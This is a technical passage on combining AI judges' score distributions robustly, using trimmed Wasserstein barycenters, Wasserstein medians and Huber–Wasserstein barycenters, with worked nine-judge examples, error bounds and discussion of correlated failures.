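The worst available start on the news-summary panel, with α = 0.2, puts the centre at E's report of 1. C is farthest from this centre, at distance 3.54, so the first round discards C. The new centre is the barycenter of the other four, which has a mean of 3.125. E is 2.14 from it and C only 1.40, so the second round brings C back and discards E, and the third round changes nothing.

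Each round lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, because the new weights are the best for the old centre and the new centre is the best for the new weights. Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robust clustering tools based on optimal transportation* that a more general version of the algorithm stops at a local minimum and cannot cycle. Their proof covers distributions with densities and distributions on finitely many points, such as grades from 1 to 5.

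The algorithm can stop at a local minimum that keeps corrupted judges. Suppose two corrupted judges put all their probability on 1, three sound judges put all theirs on 4, and α is 0.4, so three of the five judges remain after trimming. From a start at 1, the algorithm keeps both corrupted judges and one sound judge, whose barycenter is at 2. The corrupted judges are at distance 1 from this barycenter and the sound ones at distance 2, so the algorithm stops there with a trimmed variance of 2. From a start at 4, it keeps the three sound judges and reaches a variance of zero.

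The restarts are therefore part of the protection against corrupted judges. When the number of reports is moderate, del Barrio and colleagues recommend starting from the reports instead of from random centres. If a small panel has equal weights and α corresponds to a whole number of judges, it can avoid the problem by trying every possible set of discards. There are 286 ways to discard three judges out of 13, but about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to discard 30 reports out of 100, which is too many to try.

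Computing barycenters takes most of the time, since several starts with many rounds each can require thousands of them. For scores on one scale, each barycenter is quick to compute because it is an average of quantile functions. If judges reported joint distributions over several attributes, such as accuracy and clarity, the distance and the barycenter would generally have no formula. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues considered the general numerical methods of the time too slow to use with trimming.

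Normal distributions are an important exception. If two of them have means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

W2² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½).

In one dimension, the squared Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. The barycenter of normal distributions is also normal, and its mean is the weighted average of their means. In one dimension its standard deviation is the weighted average of theirs, and in several dimensions a short iteration finds its covariance matrix. The same holds for any family made up of shifted and, in certain ways, stretched versions of one basic shape. Trimmed barycenters also stay within such families.

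Averaging the covariance matrices instead would exaggerate the spread. For three normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.2, 1 and 2, the barycenter's standard deviation is 1.07, while averaging the variances gives 1.30. Both tests compare the method with this simpler average of means and covariance matrices.

### A simulated study with 100 hospitals

In the first test, 100 hospitals each take two measurements from 100 patients and send only an estimated mean and covariance matrix to the statistician running the study. Nine-tenths of the population follow a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, which is the target. The other tenth follow a normal distribution with the same spread but centred at (4, 4), and the study treats them as outliers.

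Each hospital already guards against outliers by using the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), a robust estimator based on the most compact group containing a chosen share of the data, here 80%. The MCD gives a reasonable estimate as long as no more than 20 of the 100 patients are outliers. If every patient had the same 10% chance of being an outlier, a hospital would have more than 20 outliers with probability 0.00081, so the expected number of failures among 100 hospitals would be about 0.08.

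But in their simulation, Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues let the share of outliers vary between hospitals, with an average of 10%. Five hospitals received more than 20 outliers and sent badly wrong estimates. The corrupted fraction ε was therefore 0.05, although every hospital had followed the protocol in good faith.

They then combined the 100 estimates in three ways and plotted the results. The average of the means and covariance matrices was visibly off target. The plain barycenter was closer but still showed the effect of the five bad estimates. The trimmed barycenter with α = 0.2 practically coincided with the target. This was one simulated study, and they compared the results by eye, without giving numerical errors.

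The trimming level was four times the corrupted fraction, so the method discarded at least 15 sound hospitals. That did little harm because 80 hospitals remained and they largely agreed. Trimming could do more harm to a panel of five AI judges, which would lose two at α = 0.4. If only one of those two was faulty, the other would be a sound judge, and the tie between C and D shows how much it can matter which sound judge is discarded.

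### The Palomar sky survey

The second test used 132,402 real observations of six astronomical variables from the Digitized Palomar Sky Survey. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues computed an MCD estimate from the full data set as a reference. They then drew 100 random subsamples of 5,000 observations, computed an MCD estimate from each, and combined the estimates.

About 65% of the estimates closely resembled the reference, while nearly 35% clustered tightly around a different centre. The data appear to contain at least two large groups of objects, and small changes in their proportions can switch the MCD from one solution to the other. The table gives the squared W2 distance from each combined estimate to the reference, with results for subsamples of 10,000 in the last column.

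| Combined estimate | Subsamples of 5,000 | Subsamples of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of means and covariance matrices | 87,260 | 73,850 |
| Trimmed barycenter, α = 0.1 | 71,460 | 54,858 |
| Trimmed barycenter, α = 0.2 | 33,954 | 21,579 |
| Trimmed barycenter, α = 0.3 | 6,426 | 1,517 |
| Trimmed barycenter, α = 0.4 | 357 | 176 |

The units combine six different measurements, so only the ratios are easy to interpret. With subsamples of 5,000, the squared distance at α = 0.4 is less than 0.5% of that for the simple average. It is about one-eighteenth of the squared distance at α = 0.3, where the 70 retained estimates still include roughly five of the 35 discrepant ones.

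A calculation explains most of this pattern. If the reports form two tight groups, the barycenter lies between them, and its distance from the larger group is proportional to the smaller group's share of the retained weight. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts that share from about 25/90 to 15/80, which should reduce the squared distance by 54%. The measured reduction is 52%. Trimming therefore reduces the smaller group's influence gradually as α increases, and removes it completely only when α reaches that group's share of the total weight.

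This test shows that the method can recover the majority's answer even when more than a third of the reports disagree with it. It doesn't show that the majority was right, because the reference is another MCD estimate of the same data and the minority estimates appear to reflect real structure in the survey. On a panel of AI judges, a minority of this size could likewise consist of judges that aren't faulty but read the rubric differently.

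The computation was manageable on a laptop. The MCD took 120 seconds on the full data and 45 seconds on all 100 subsamples of 5,000. Computing the trimmed barycenter at α = 0.3 took another 31 seconds. Repeating this for 51 trimming levels took 29 minutes.

### Choosing the trimming level

Those 51 levels ran from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01, and Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues plotted the trimmed variance at each one. The trimmed variance never rises as α increases, because the method can always discard the farthest of the remaining reports. The guide to the best α is therefore how fast the curve falls, not its lowest value. The curve drops steeply while the method is removing reports far from the others, and levels off once the remaining reports resemble each other. In the sky-survey test, this plot and a plot of the estimates themselves suggested trimming at least 35%.

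On the news-summary panel, with E at 1, the trimmed variance falls from 1.64 with no trimming to 0.22 at α = 0.2, and then only to 0.17 at α = 0.4. The small second drop suggests stopping at 0.2. Increasing α to 0.4 removes ordinary disagreement between sound judges and creates the tie between C and D.

The trimming levels stop at 0.5 because higher levels can retain only a minority of the panel's reports. A few judges who agree closely could then replace a majority whose reports vary more.

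Choosing α from a plot works well for one large estimation problem, but a panel of AI judges may have to grade thousands of items, with only a handful of reports on each, and nobody can inspect a plot for every item. Developers could average the curves over a batch of items and choose a single α, although this may miss rare items on which many judges fail together. If they can instead put an upper bound on the corrupted fraction, α should be at least that large. When α is too low, the remaining discrepant reports still distort the result, as the sky-survey test shows. Setting it too high does little harm when there are many similar reports, as in the hospital test, but does more harm on a small panel.

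del Barrio and colleagues use stability as a further check. If a centre represents a real group of reports, discarding slightly more weight should barely move it. A centre that jumps as α changes probably lies between groups that do not belong together.

### Several centres for a divided panel

Some panels have no single centre. Suppose three judges are certain that the score is 2 and three are certain that it is 4. At α = 1/3, the method keeps four judges, and the best four are all three from one side and one from the other. The result is either 2.5 or 3.5, each with a trimmed variance of 0.75. Neither matches any judge's opinion, and the method can choose between them only by an arbitrary tie-break.

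del Barrio and colleagues extend the method to several centres, under the name trimmed k-barycenters. The k in that name counts centres, while k here counts judges, so let c be the number of centres. The method looks for centres M₁, …, M_c and retained weights that minimise the weighted sum of each report's squared distance to its nearest centre. The limits on the weights are the same as before. With c = 2 and no trimming, the divided panel has centres at 2 and 4 and a variance of zero.

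The algorithm has one added step, which assigns each report to its nearest centre. It then ranks all the reports by distance to their assigned centres, discards the farthest and computes a new barycenter for each group. The retained reports lie within c balls of equal radius. The existence and consistency theorems still hold, and convergence to a single solution again depends on uniqueness.

In one application, del Barrio and colleagues grouped 36 countries and territories in the Americas by the age distribution of their populations. They tried all 30 combinations of two to six centres and trimming levels from 1/36 to 6/36. The method discarded the Virgin Islands in 28 combinations, Canada in 22, and no other population in more than seven, so they trimmed only these two. They chose four centres because those centres hardly moved as the trimming level changed, while solutions with five or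 six included at least one unstable group.

Trimming separated two groups less cleanly in data from flow cytometry, which measures properties of individual cells. The data consisted of 30 samples of T cells taken after stimulation and 13 taken before. Del Barrio and colleagues summarised each sample by five normal distributions, pooled all the distributions, and looked for five centres at α = 0.5. The method discarded 89% of the distributions from the smaller group but also 33% of those from the larger one. The smaller group made up 30% of the distributions before trimming and between 6 and 7% after. *optimalFlow* (2019) later used trimmed k-barycenters for the same kind of data.

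Heavy trimming can also remove an important group. In simulations with nine groups, the method lost the central group as the trimming level α approached 0.5, but at low α it kept errors from the estimates it combined. It performed best at around α = 0.2.

For AI judges, several centres would be most useful when the dissenting group is too large to treat as outliers. The panel could then report both positions with their weights and pass the item to a human. The method does not show which group is right. Two corrupted judges that submit the same report form a very compact group, so with c = 2 they may receive their own centre instead of being discarded.

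## A nine-judge panel worked through by hand

A developer with nine judges needs to know how far a few corrupted reports can move the combined result. The consistency theorem describes panels that grow without limit, but the bound derived here applies to a panel of any size. This bound does not come from a published paper. Its proof uses only the definition of the trimmed barycenter and the triangle inequality, so it also holds when judges report joint distributions over several attributes.

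### How far corrupted reports can move the result

Suppose k judges have equal weight, m of them are corrupted, and every honest report lies within W2 distance r of the truth, meaning the distribution a perfect judge would report. The method trims t ≥ m reports and keeps the other n = k − t. We also need n > m, so that at least one of the retained reports is honest.

1. At least n reports are honest. If we kept n of them and used the truth as the centre, the squared distances would add up to at most nr².
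2. The trimmed barycenter has the smallest such total over all choices of reports and centre. Its own total is therefore also at most nr², whichever reports it keeps.
3. At least n − m of the retained reports are honest. Their squared distances to the barycenter add up to at most nr², so the nearest of them is within r√(n/(n − m)) of it.
4. That honest report is within r of the truth, so the barycenter is within r(1 + √(n/(n − m))) of the truth.
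5. No single squared distance can exceed the total, so every retained report is within r√n of the barycenter. The method must therefore discard any corrupted report that is farther than r(1 + √(n/(n − m)) + √n) from the truth.

For nine judges with m = t = 2, the barycenter is within 2.18r of the truth, and the method excludes any corrupted report more than 4.83r away. With m = t = 4, the 2.18r bound rises to 3.24r. On a bounded scale, the exclusion guarantee is useful only if the honest judges agree fairly well. If the truth is 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, no report can be more than 7 points away, so once r exceeds about 1.45, no report is far enough away to guarantee its exclusion.

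These bounds are not claimed to be tight. Suppose five honest judges are r above the truth, two are r below it, and two corrupted judges are just under 3r above it. The method keeps the corrupted pair and discards the two low judges, for an error of 1.57r. For scores on one scale, a sharper argument gives a bound close to this error. The total squared distance of the retained reports from their average is the sum of the spread within the honest group, the spread within the corrupted group, and a term that depends on the gap between the two groups' averages. Since the last term cannot exceed nr², the error is at most r(1 + √(m/(n − m))), where n is the number of retained reports and m is the number of those that are corrupted. This bound is 1.63r for m = t = 2 and 3r for m = t = 4.

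Published results for similar rules give similar figures. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a rule that averages the k − m reports with the smallest diameter, which is the largest distance between any two of them. The retained set and the honest set must share at least k − 2m reports, and the proof uses this overlap to show that the result lies within 2m/(k − m) honest diameters of the honest average. With nine judges, the result is therefore at most 2.14r from the truth if two are corrupted, and at most 4.2r if four are. The theorem concerns vectors, but it also applies to scores on one scale because quantile functions average in the same way.

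Stronger theorems exist for large samples. *Robust, sub-Gaussian mean estimators in metric spaces* gives error bounds that shrink as the number of honest reports grows, but it assumes those reports are independent draws and the corrupted fraction ε is known. Its trimming formula also rules out small panels. With two corrupted judges out of nine and 95% confidence, the estimator would have to trim six values from each end, but the theorem requires trimming fewer than half.

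### Two corrupted judges, far away and close by

Suppose nine judges report distributions of the same shape on a scale from 0 to 10, so the W2 distance between two reports is the difference between their means. The truth has a mean of 3.0. Seven honest judges have means of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1, 3.1 and 3.2, so r is 0.2. The table gives the panel's mean, with two judges trimmed, for two kinds of corruption and for a third case in which the seven honest judges share a bias.

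| The seven judges | The other two | Plain barycenter | Trimmed barycenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, around 3.0 | Corrupted, both at 9 | 4.34 | 3.01 |
| Honest, around 3.0 | Corrupted, both at 3.3 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Biased by +1, around 4.0 | Accurate, both at 3.0 | 3.79 | 4.01 |

These results are easy to check by hand. For reports of the same shape, the method finds the seven means with the smallest variance. The minimum covariance determinant, which the hospitals in the earlier simulation used, reduces to the same calculation for single numbers. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) explains that this calculation only requires sorting the numbers and comparing sets of consecutive values. Nine sorted means contain just three sets of seven consecutive values.

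With the corrupted pair at 9, the lowest seven means have a variance of 0.016. The middle seven, which include one corrupted judge, have a variance of 4.34, and the top seven have 7.16. The method therefore keeps the lowest seven, and the panel's mean is 3.01. The exclusion bound already guaranteed that the pair would be excluded, because the pair is 6 points from the truth and 4.83r is only 0.97 here.

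With the corrupted pair at 3.3, the top seven means have the smallest variance, 0.0139 compared with 0.0155 for the honest seven, so the method keeps both corrupted judges and discards the honest judges at 2.8 and 2.9. Its result, 3.14, is worse than the plain mean of 3.08 because trimming removed the reports that would have balanced the corrupted ones.

The method keeps a pair of identical corrupted reports up to about 3.32 and discards them above that, so an attacker who knew the honest reports would aim for roughly that value. The pair can raise the trimmed mean to about 3.15 at most. The plain mean would reach 4.57 if both corrupted judges reported 10.

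The bound of 2.18r would allow an error of 0.44 on this panel, about three times the largest error the pair can cause. It is loose partly because r describes only the most extreme honest judge. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) uses a more informative measure, how far the honest average can move when some honest reports are deleted. Deleting any two of the seven leaves a mean between 2.96 and 3.08, at most 0.08 from the truth. The paper's theorem limits the error to twice this figure, or 0.16. The theorem applies to a rule that searches for a large set with this kind of stability, and such a rule may not choose the set with the smallest variance.

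A second pass can restore honest judges that trimming has removed. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw describe a reweighting step that readmits every point within a cutoff distance of the trimmed centre. The cutoff depends on the spread of the retained points, and for normal data it would include 97.5% of all points. With the corrupted pair at 3.3, the standard settings readmit everything between about 2.73 and 3.56, so all nine judges are included and the mean returns to 3.08. With the pair at 9, the step readmits no one, and the mean stays at 3.01.

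### When the majority shares a bias

In the third case, the seven judges in the majority all overrate the item by one point, perhaps because they all miss the same false claim. The other two give the accurate mean of 3.0, and nobody submits an arbitrary report. The seven still have the smallest variance, so the method discards the two accurate judges. Trimming raises the panel's mean from 3.79 to 4.01.

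The exclusion bound guarantees this outcome. Its proof assumes only that most of the reports lie within distance r of some point, which need not be the truth. Here the seven lie within 0.2 of 4.0, so the bound excludes any report more than 0.97 from 4.0, including those of the accurate judges, which are exactly 1 away. In general, if the majority shares a bias b and its reports lie within r of the truth shifted by b, the trimmed result is within 2.18r of that shifted value. Its error is then at least b − 2.18r, and the method is certain to discard a pair of accurate judges once b exceeds 4.83r. On this panel it discards them at a much smaller bias, about 0.24.

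One could instead count the shared bias as part of r. All nine judges are within 1.2 of the truth, so none is corrupted by that standard, and the bound still holds with m = 0. But it then allows an error of 2.4, which is too large to be very useful. For r to be small when measured from the truth, the judges must be accurate as well as consistent, and we can check only their consistency from the panel's reports.

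The trimmed variance is 0.0155 whether the seven judges agree around 3.0 or around 4.0. Reweighting does not help either, because its cutoff of 0.44 still excludes the two accurate judges. Without a trusted grade for at least some items, a user cannot tell whether the discarded judges were corrupted, as in the first panel, or right, as in the third.

Two dissenters are not much of a clue either. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for how often a panel of independent advisers splits on a yes-or-no question with at least two votes on each side. For nine advisers who are each right 90% of the time, this happens on 22.5% of questions, so disagreement on this scale is normal even in a panel with no faulty members and no shared bias.

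### Choosing α when m is unknown

The bound assumes that t is at least m, but developers rarely know how many judges are corrupted on a given item. The next table shows how each trimming level affects two panels. The first is the panel with two corrupted judges at 9. The second has four corrupted judges at 9 and five honest ones at 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2.

| Judges trimmed (t) | α | Two corrupted at 9 | Four corrupted at 9 |
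|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.34 | 5.67 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 3.76 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 3.01 | 4.71 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3.05 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 3.02 or 3.08 (tie) | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 3.05 | 9.00 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 2.97 to 3.13 (four-way tie) | 9.00 |

When t is smaller than m, at least one corrupted report remains and can pull the mean any distance on an unbounded scale. Trimming two judges when four are corrupted leaves an error of 1.71. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove a general version of this in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. When many devices train a shared model and some send arbitrary updates, a rule designed to withstand t corrupted updates may have an unlimited error if there are more than t.

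Trimming too many judges does less harm than trimming too few. Let s be the root mean squared distance of the honest reports from their own average. Chen, Zhang and Huang show that any rule that can withstand t corrupted reports has a worst-case error of at least s√(t/(k − m − t)) when m of the k reports are actually corrupted. For nine judges, two of them corrupted, this bound is 0.63s at t = 2, 0.87s at t = 3 and 1.15s at t = 4. Even with no corrupted judges, a rule that can withstand four has a worst-case error of at least 0.89s. The first panel in the table is far from the worst case, and overtrimming moves its mean by only a few hundredths.

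The method can return the corrupted judges' score when it trims more than half of the reports. With four corrupted judges and t = 5, only four reports remain. The four identical reports at 9 have zero variance, while any four honest reports have some spread, so the method returns exactly 9 even though five of the nine judges are honest. The condition n > m excludes this case, since both are 4 here. With two corrupted judges, t would have to be 7 for 9 to be a possible result. The method would then keep two reports, which could be the pair at 9, the pair at 3.0 or the pair at 3.1, since all three pairs have zero variance.

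The breakdown point of the trimmed mean on a line is therefore min(t + 1, n)/k. For nine judges it rises from 1/9 with no trimming to 5/9 at t = 4, then falls to 4/9 at t = 5 and 3/9 at t = 6. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw report the same pattern for the minimum covariance determinant, whose breakdown point in large samples approaches the smaller of the trimmed and retained shares. If a developer knows only that most of the judges are honest, t = 4 is the only choice that covers every possible m.

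If honest judges may be in the minority, no single answer can be reliable, but a weaker guarantee is possible. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant cover the data with several nearly separate stable sets and choose one at random. If a share p of the data is honest and the honest reports are stable, the average of the chosen set is close to the truth with probability at least p/2. For four honest judges out of nine, the guaranteed probability is only 2/9.

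The reports can also be used to help choose t. Li and Jin (2026), in *Initial Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, measure the distance from the centre to the nearest excluded point, relative to the spread of the retained points. This relative distance tends to peak just before a group of outliers enters the retained set, because the outliers inflate the spread once included. Their rule starts with about half the data, increases the number of retained points, and stops at the first size where the relative distance is at least as large as at all nearby sizes.

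On the panel with two corrupted judges at 9, the squared relative distance is 1.0 when the method keeps five judges, 1.9 for six, 937 for seven and 4.2 for eight. The rule would therefore keep seven and trim exactly the corrupted pair. But it also keeps seven in the shared-bias case, where the distance peaks at 27, and there it removes the accurate pair. Li and Jin's theory covers large samples from a smooth, single-peaked distribution with a little contamination at one point, so applying the rule to nine judges is an extrapolation. On a real panel, the peak in the distance would often be much less clear than it is here at 937.

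### Judges that fail together

The proof of the bound does not require judges to be independent. The bound applies to each item separately, even if the corrupted judges copy one another or react to the honest reports. Dependence between judges matters only because it can affect whether m exceeds t on an item.

Suppose each of nine judges fails on 10% of items. If they fail independently, the number of failures per item follows a binomial distribution. But if some items are harder for the whole panel, failures cluster on those items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) models this with a beta-binomial distribution. Each item's failure rate is drawn from a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the average failure rate, ρ is the correlation between two judges' failures, and s = 1/ρ − 1. Judges then fail independently at that item's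 rate. The table applies this formula to the nine judges.

| Correlation ρ | More than two fail | More than four fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.2 | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.4 | 13.7% | 7.1% |

Raising t from 2 to 4 reduces the share of items without a guarantee about sixtyfold when failures are independent, but only halves it when they have a correlation of 0.4. Heavier trimming therefore protects well against scattered faults but poorly against clustered ones. Adding judges of the same kind has a similar weakness, because on items where the whole panel has a high failure rate, a larger panel contains more failures.

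Yang, Hou and Yang tested the beta-binomial formula on majority votes among repeated samples from one model. On two sets of answer pairs, assuming independence gave median errors of 7.8 and 9.3 percentage points in the predicted accuracy of the vote, and the formula reduced these to 0.8 and 0.4 points. The formula also seems to work when the judges are different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average error rate of 32.5% and a mean correlation of 0.391 on 1,000 items. With these values, the formula predicts that all nine judges are wrong on about 47 items, while assuming independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli counted 51.

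Even a weak correlation can do serious damage when many units depend on the same condition. In the hospital simulation by Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues, each hospital's share of outliers came from a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 36. The resulting correlation between two patients at the same hospital was only 0.024, but it was enough to spoil five hospitals' estimates. Trimming worked because the excess outliers were concentrated in those few hospitals. AI judges that share a weakness are more like patients at one hospital, since a difficult item affects many of them at once.

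### A hidden factor that more judges cannot remove

Condorcet's jury theorem gives the classic argument for larger panels. If jurors vote independently and each is right more often than not, the probability of a correct majority approaches one as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that most real juries do not meet the independence condition, because every juror sees the same evidence. If we know that a defendant is guilty and that ten jurors have voted to acquit, the evidence is probably misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably vote to acquit too.

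In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes. Jurors are independent once the evidence is fixed, and each is more likely than not to read it as an ideal observer would. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, its majority verdict converges on the ideal observer's. The probability of a correct majority therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below one.

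Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases, and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single juror is right in 74% of cases, and a majority of nine in 88.4%. No larger jury can exceed 90%. By contrast, when jurors follow an opinion leader, the majority's accuracy still usually approaches 100% as the jury grows, only more slowly, as long as the correlations are not too high, according to Dietrich and List.

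The same reasoning, combined with the consistency theorem, applies to trimmed barycenters. Let Z be a hidden factor that affects every judge on an item, such as a fluent false claim in the text or a gap common to the models' training data. Suppose that, given Z, the judges' reports are independent draws from one law. If that law has a unique trimmed barycenter, the panel's trimmed barycenter converges to it as the number of judges grows. If Z shifts every report by b, the limit also shifts by b.

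The simplest case is a plain average in which each judge's mean equals the truth plus a shared bias b plus an independent error with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/k.

In the example with the biased majority, b is 1 and σ is about 0.12. The second term is only 0.0016 for nine such judges, so even an infinite panel would be a full point too high. *Limits for the precision and value of information from dependent sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derives upper limits on their combined precision.

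Trimming can help when a hidden factor affects only a minority of the judges. If three of the nine judges come from one model family and share a weakness, they may all fail on the same item, but with t = 3 or t = 4 the exclusion bound still applies in full, however strongly the three depend on one another. A developer should therefore choose judges so that no single cause could affect more than t of them at once.

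## Robust averages that keep every judge

Trimming discards distant reports, but other robust averages keep every judge and limit how strongly a distant report can pull the result. The plain barycenter minimises squared distances, so a report's pull grows in proportion to its distance, and one corrupted judge can move the result anywhere. In a median, the pull is the same at every distance. In other rules, the pull grows with distance up to a cutoff, then either stays constant or drops to zero.

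### Wasserstein medians

The median of a set of numbers has the smallest total distance to them, without squaring. Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2023), in *Wasserstein medians*, extend this to distributions. Their median is the distribution P that minimises

λ₁W1(P, P₁) + … + λₖW1(P, Pₖ),

where W1 is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. On a line, W1 is the integral of |F(u) − G(u)| over u from 0 to 1. The problem therefore splits by quantile level, as it does for the barycenter, and the median's value at each u is the weighted median of F₁(u), …, Fₖ(u).

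For the news-summary panel with judge E at 1, the median is 3, 4, 4 and 4 on the four quarters. Its mean is 3.75, compared with 3.4 for the plain barycenter and 4 for the trimmed barycenter. With an odd number of equally weighted judges, every value in the median is a score some judge reported, so the result never contains a grade such as 3.2.

Carlier and colleagues prove that the median's breakdown point is the smallest total weight of any group of judges holding at least half the weight. For nine equal judges this is 5/9, the highest value any translation-equivariant rule can reach. Unequal weights can reduce the protection, since a judge with half the weight can move the median without the others. The theorem concerns unlimited scales, but the column-by-column calculation also gives a guarantee for grades from 1 to 5. If fewer than half the judges on an equally weighted panel are corrupted,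 the median at each quantile level lies between the lowest and highest honest values.

On a line, the median is unique unless some group of judges holds exactly half the weight. If one of two equal judges is certain of 2 and the other is certain of 4, every distribution between 2 and 4 is a median. Carlier and colleagues describe two ways to choose one. The first averages the quantile functions of the lowest and highest medians, which puts all the probability on 3, as the barycenter does. The second averages their cumulative probabilities, which puts half on 2 and half on 4, as the mixture does.

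Once a developer has settled on one of these choices, the median changes gradually, moving by at most the sum of the W1 distances that the reports move. Trimmed barycenters have no such property, as the near-tie between judges C and D showed. But if judges with more than half the weight submit identical reports, the median is exactly that report, whatever the other judges submit. So if five of nine equally weighted judges submit the same wrong report, they decide the result, even if the other four are right.

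### An error bound for W2 medians

Minimising λ₁W2(P, P₁) + … + λₖW2(P, Pₖ) gives a W2 median. It has the same breakdown point as the W1 median but limits each report's influence as a whole, instead of separately at each quantile level. For scores on one scale, it has an error bound.

The bound starts from ordinary points. The geometric median of a set of points, which Acharya and colleagues apply to judges' scores in *RoPoLL*, minimises the sum of the distances to them. Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, proves that if a fraction 1 − ε of the points lie within r of the truth, and ε is below one half, the geometric median lies within

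r(1 − ε)/√(1 − 2ε)

of the truth. The result holds in any Hilbert space, which is a space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles work as in ordinary geometry.

The proof treats each point as pulling on the median with a force of 1, and these forces balance at the median. Suppose the median is at a distance D > r from the truth. All the honest points lie in a ball of radius r around the truth, so each one's pull has a component of at least √(1 − r²/D²) towards the truth. A corrupted point can pull the other way with a force of at most 1. The forces can balance only if (1 − ε)√(1 − r²/D²) is at most ε, and solving this for D gives the bound.

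The bound carries over to judges because W2 between two distributions on a line is the root mean squared difference between their quantile functions, which is the standard distance between functions in a Hilbert space. Minsker shows that the geometric median always lies in the convex hull of the points, so here it is a weighted average of the reported quantile functions. This guarantees that the median is also a quantile function, so it defines a valid distribution, as the barycenter does. That distribution is the W2 median.

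The W2 median is within 1.04r of the truth when two of nine judges are corrupted (ε = 2/9), and within 1.67r when four are. The table compares these bounds with the one-scale bounds for the trimmed barycenter and bounds for the W1 median. All errors are in W2.

| Rule | Two of nine corrupted | Four of nine corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| W2 median | 1.04r | 1.67r |
| W1 median | 1.53r | 2.24r |
| Trimmed barycenter, with t = m | 1.63r | 3r |

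The figures for the W1 median come from a counting argument. If the median of nine reports is too high by e at some quantile level, at least five reports are too high by e or more there, and at least 5 − m of them are honest. The squared errors of the honest reports at that level therefore add up to at least (5 − m)e². Averaged over all levels, this sum is at most (9 − m)r², so the median's squared distance from the truth is at most (9 − m)r²/(5 − m).

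The W1 median comes close to this limit only when different honest judges are wrong at different quantile levels, so that corrupted judges can combine with a few honest ones at each level. If all the reports have the same shape, the two medians coincide and lie within r of the truth. These limits describe worst cases. When two judges report a 9 and seven report about 3, the trimmed barycenter is more accurate than either median because it averages all seven honest reports.

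For joint distributions over several attributes, W2 no longer corresponds to a distance in a Hilbert space, so the argument about forces fails. The breakdown proof by Carlier and colleagues still applies but gives a weaker bound. Let C be the largest distance from the honest panel's median to any honest judge's report. Corrupting a fraction ε of the judges then moves the median by at most 2C(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For nine judges, this bound is 2.8C with two corrupted and 10C with four.

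Unless the W2 median coincides with one of the reports, it is also the barycenter in which each judge's weight is proportional to λᵢ divided by the distance between that judge's report and the median. On the news-summary panel, E gets about 4% of the weight instead of 20%, and the panel's mean is about 3.8.

### Limiting the pull of each piece of probability

Medians have a cost when every judge is honest. If honest scores differ from the truth by independent, normally distributed errors, the median of a large panel is only as accurate as the mean of a panel 64% as large. In August 2026, Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz proposed a compromise, the Huber–Wasserstein barycenter. It replaces the squared distance in the transport cost with the Huber loss

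ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| is at most h, and h|t| − h²/2 if |t| is larger,

where h is a cutoff that the user chooses. The barycenter minimises λ₁T(P, P₁) + … + λₖT(P, Pₖ), where T is the smallest average Huber loss of any transport plan. A piece of probability that has to move a distance t pulls with force t up to the cutoff and with force h beyond it.

On a line, the result B(u) at each quantile level is the value at which the limited differences balance:

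λ₁clip(B(u) − F₁(u)) + … + λₖclip(B(u) − Fₖ(u)) = 0,

where clip replaces any number above h by h and any number below −h by −h. A very large h gives the plain barycenter, and as h approaches zero the result approaches the W1 median. With normal errors, a cutoff of 1.345 standard deviations keeps about 95% of the plain barycenter's efficiency.

Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz prove that the breakdown point is essentially one half for every positive cutoff, and exactly 5/9 for nine equal judges. The cutoff determines how far a corrupted minority can move the result. If every honest report is within h of the result at some quantile level, m corrupted judges out of k can move the result at that level at most mh/(k − m) away from the honest average. For two corrupted judges out of nine, this bound is about 0.29h.

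The Huber loss acts on each piece of probability separately, which helps when only part of a report is wrong. Suppose a misread token puts a quarter of a judge's probability on 1, but the rest of the distribution is sound. Trimming may discard the whole report, whereas the Huber–Wasserstein barycenter limits the influence of the misplaced quarter and uses the other three quarters in full. The W1 median has the same advantage because it also works level by level.

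An earlier method by Jongmin Lee and Sungkyu Jung instead applies the Huber loss to the total distance between each report and the centre, which gives each report a single weight. Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz compare the two approaches on distributions whose lower half is always sound but whose upper half is far off in some reports. As the errors in the upper half grow, the single weight of each damaged report approaches zero, so its sound lower half has almost no influence either. If 20% of the reports are damaged, the variance of the estimated lower half is then 25% higher than with the Huber–Wasserstein barycenter. They note that a single weight may be appropriate when a report is wrong throughout.

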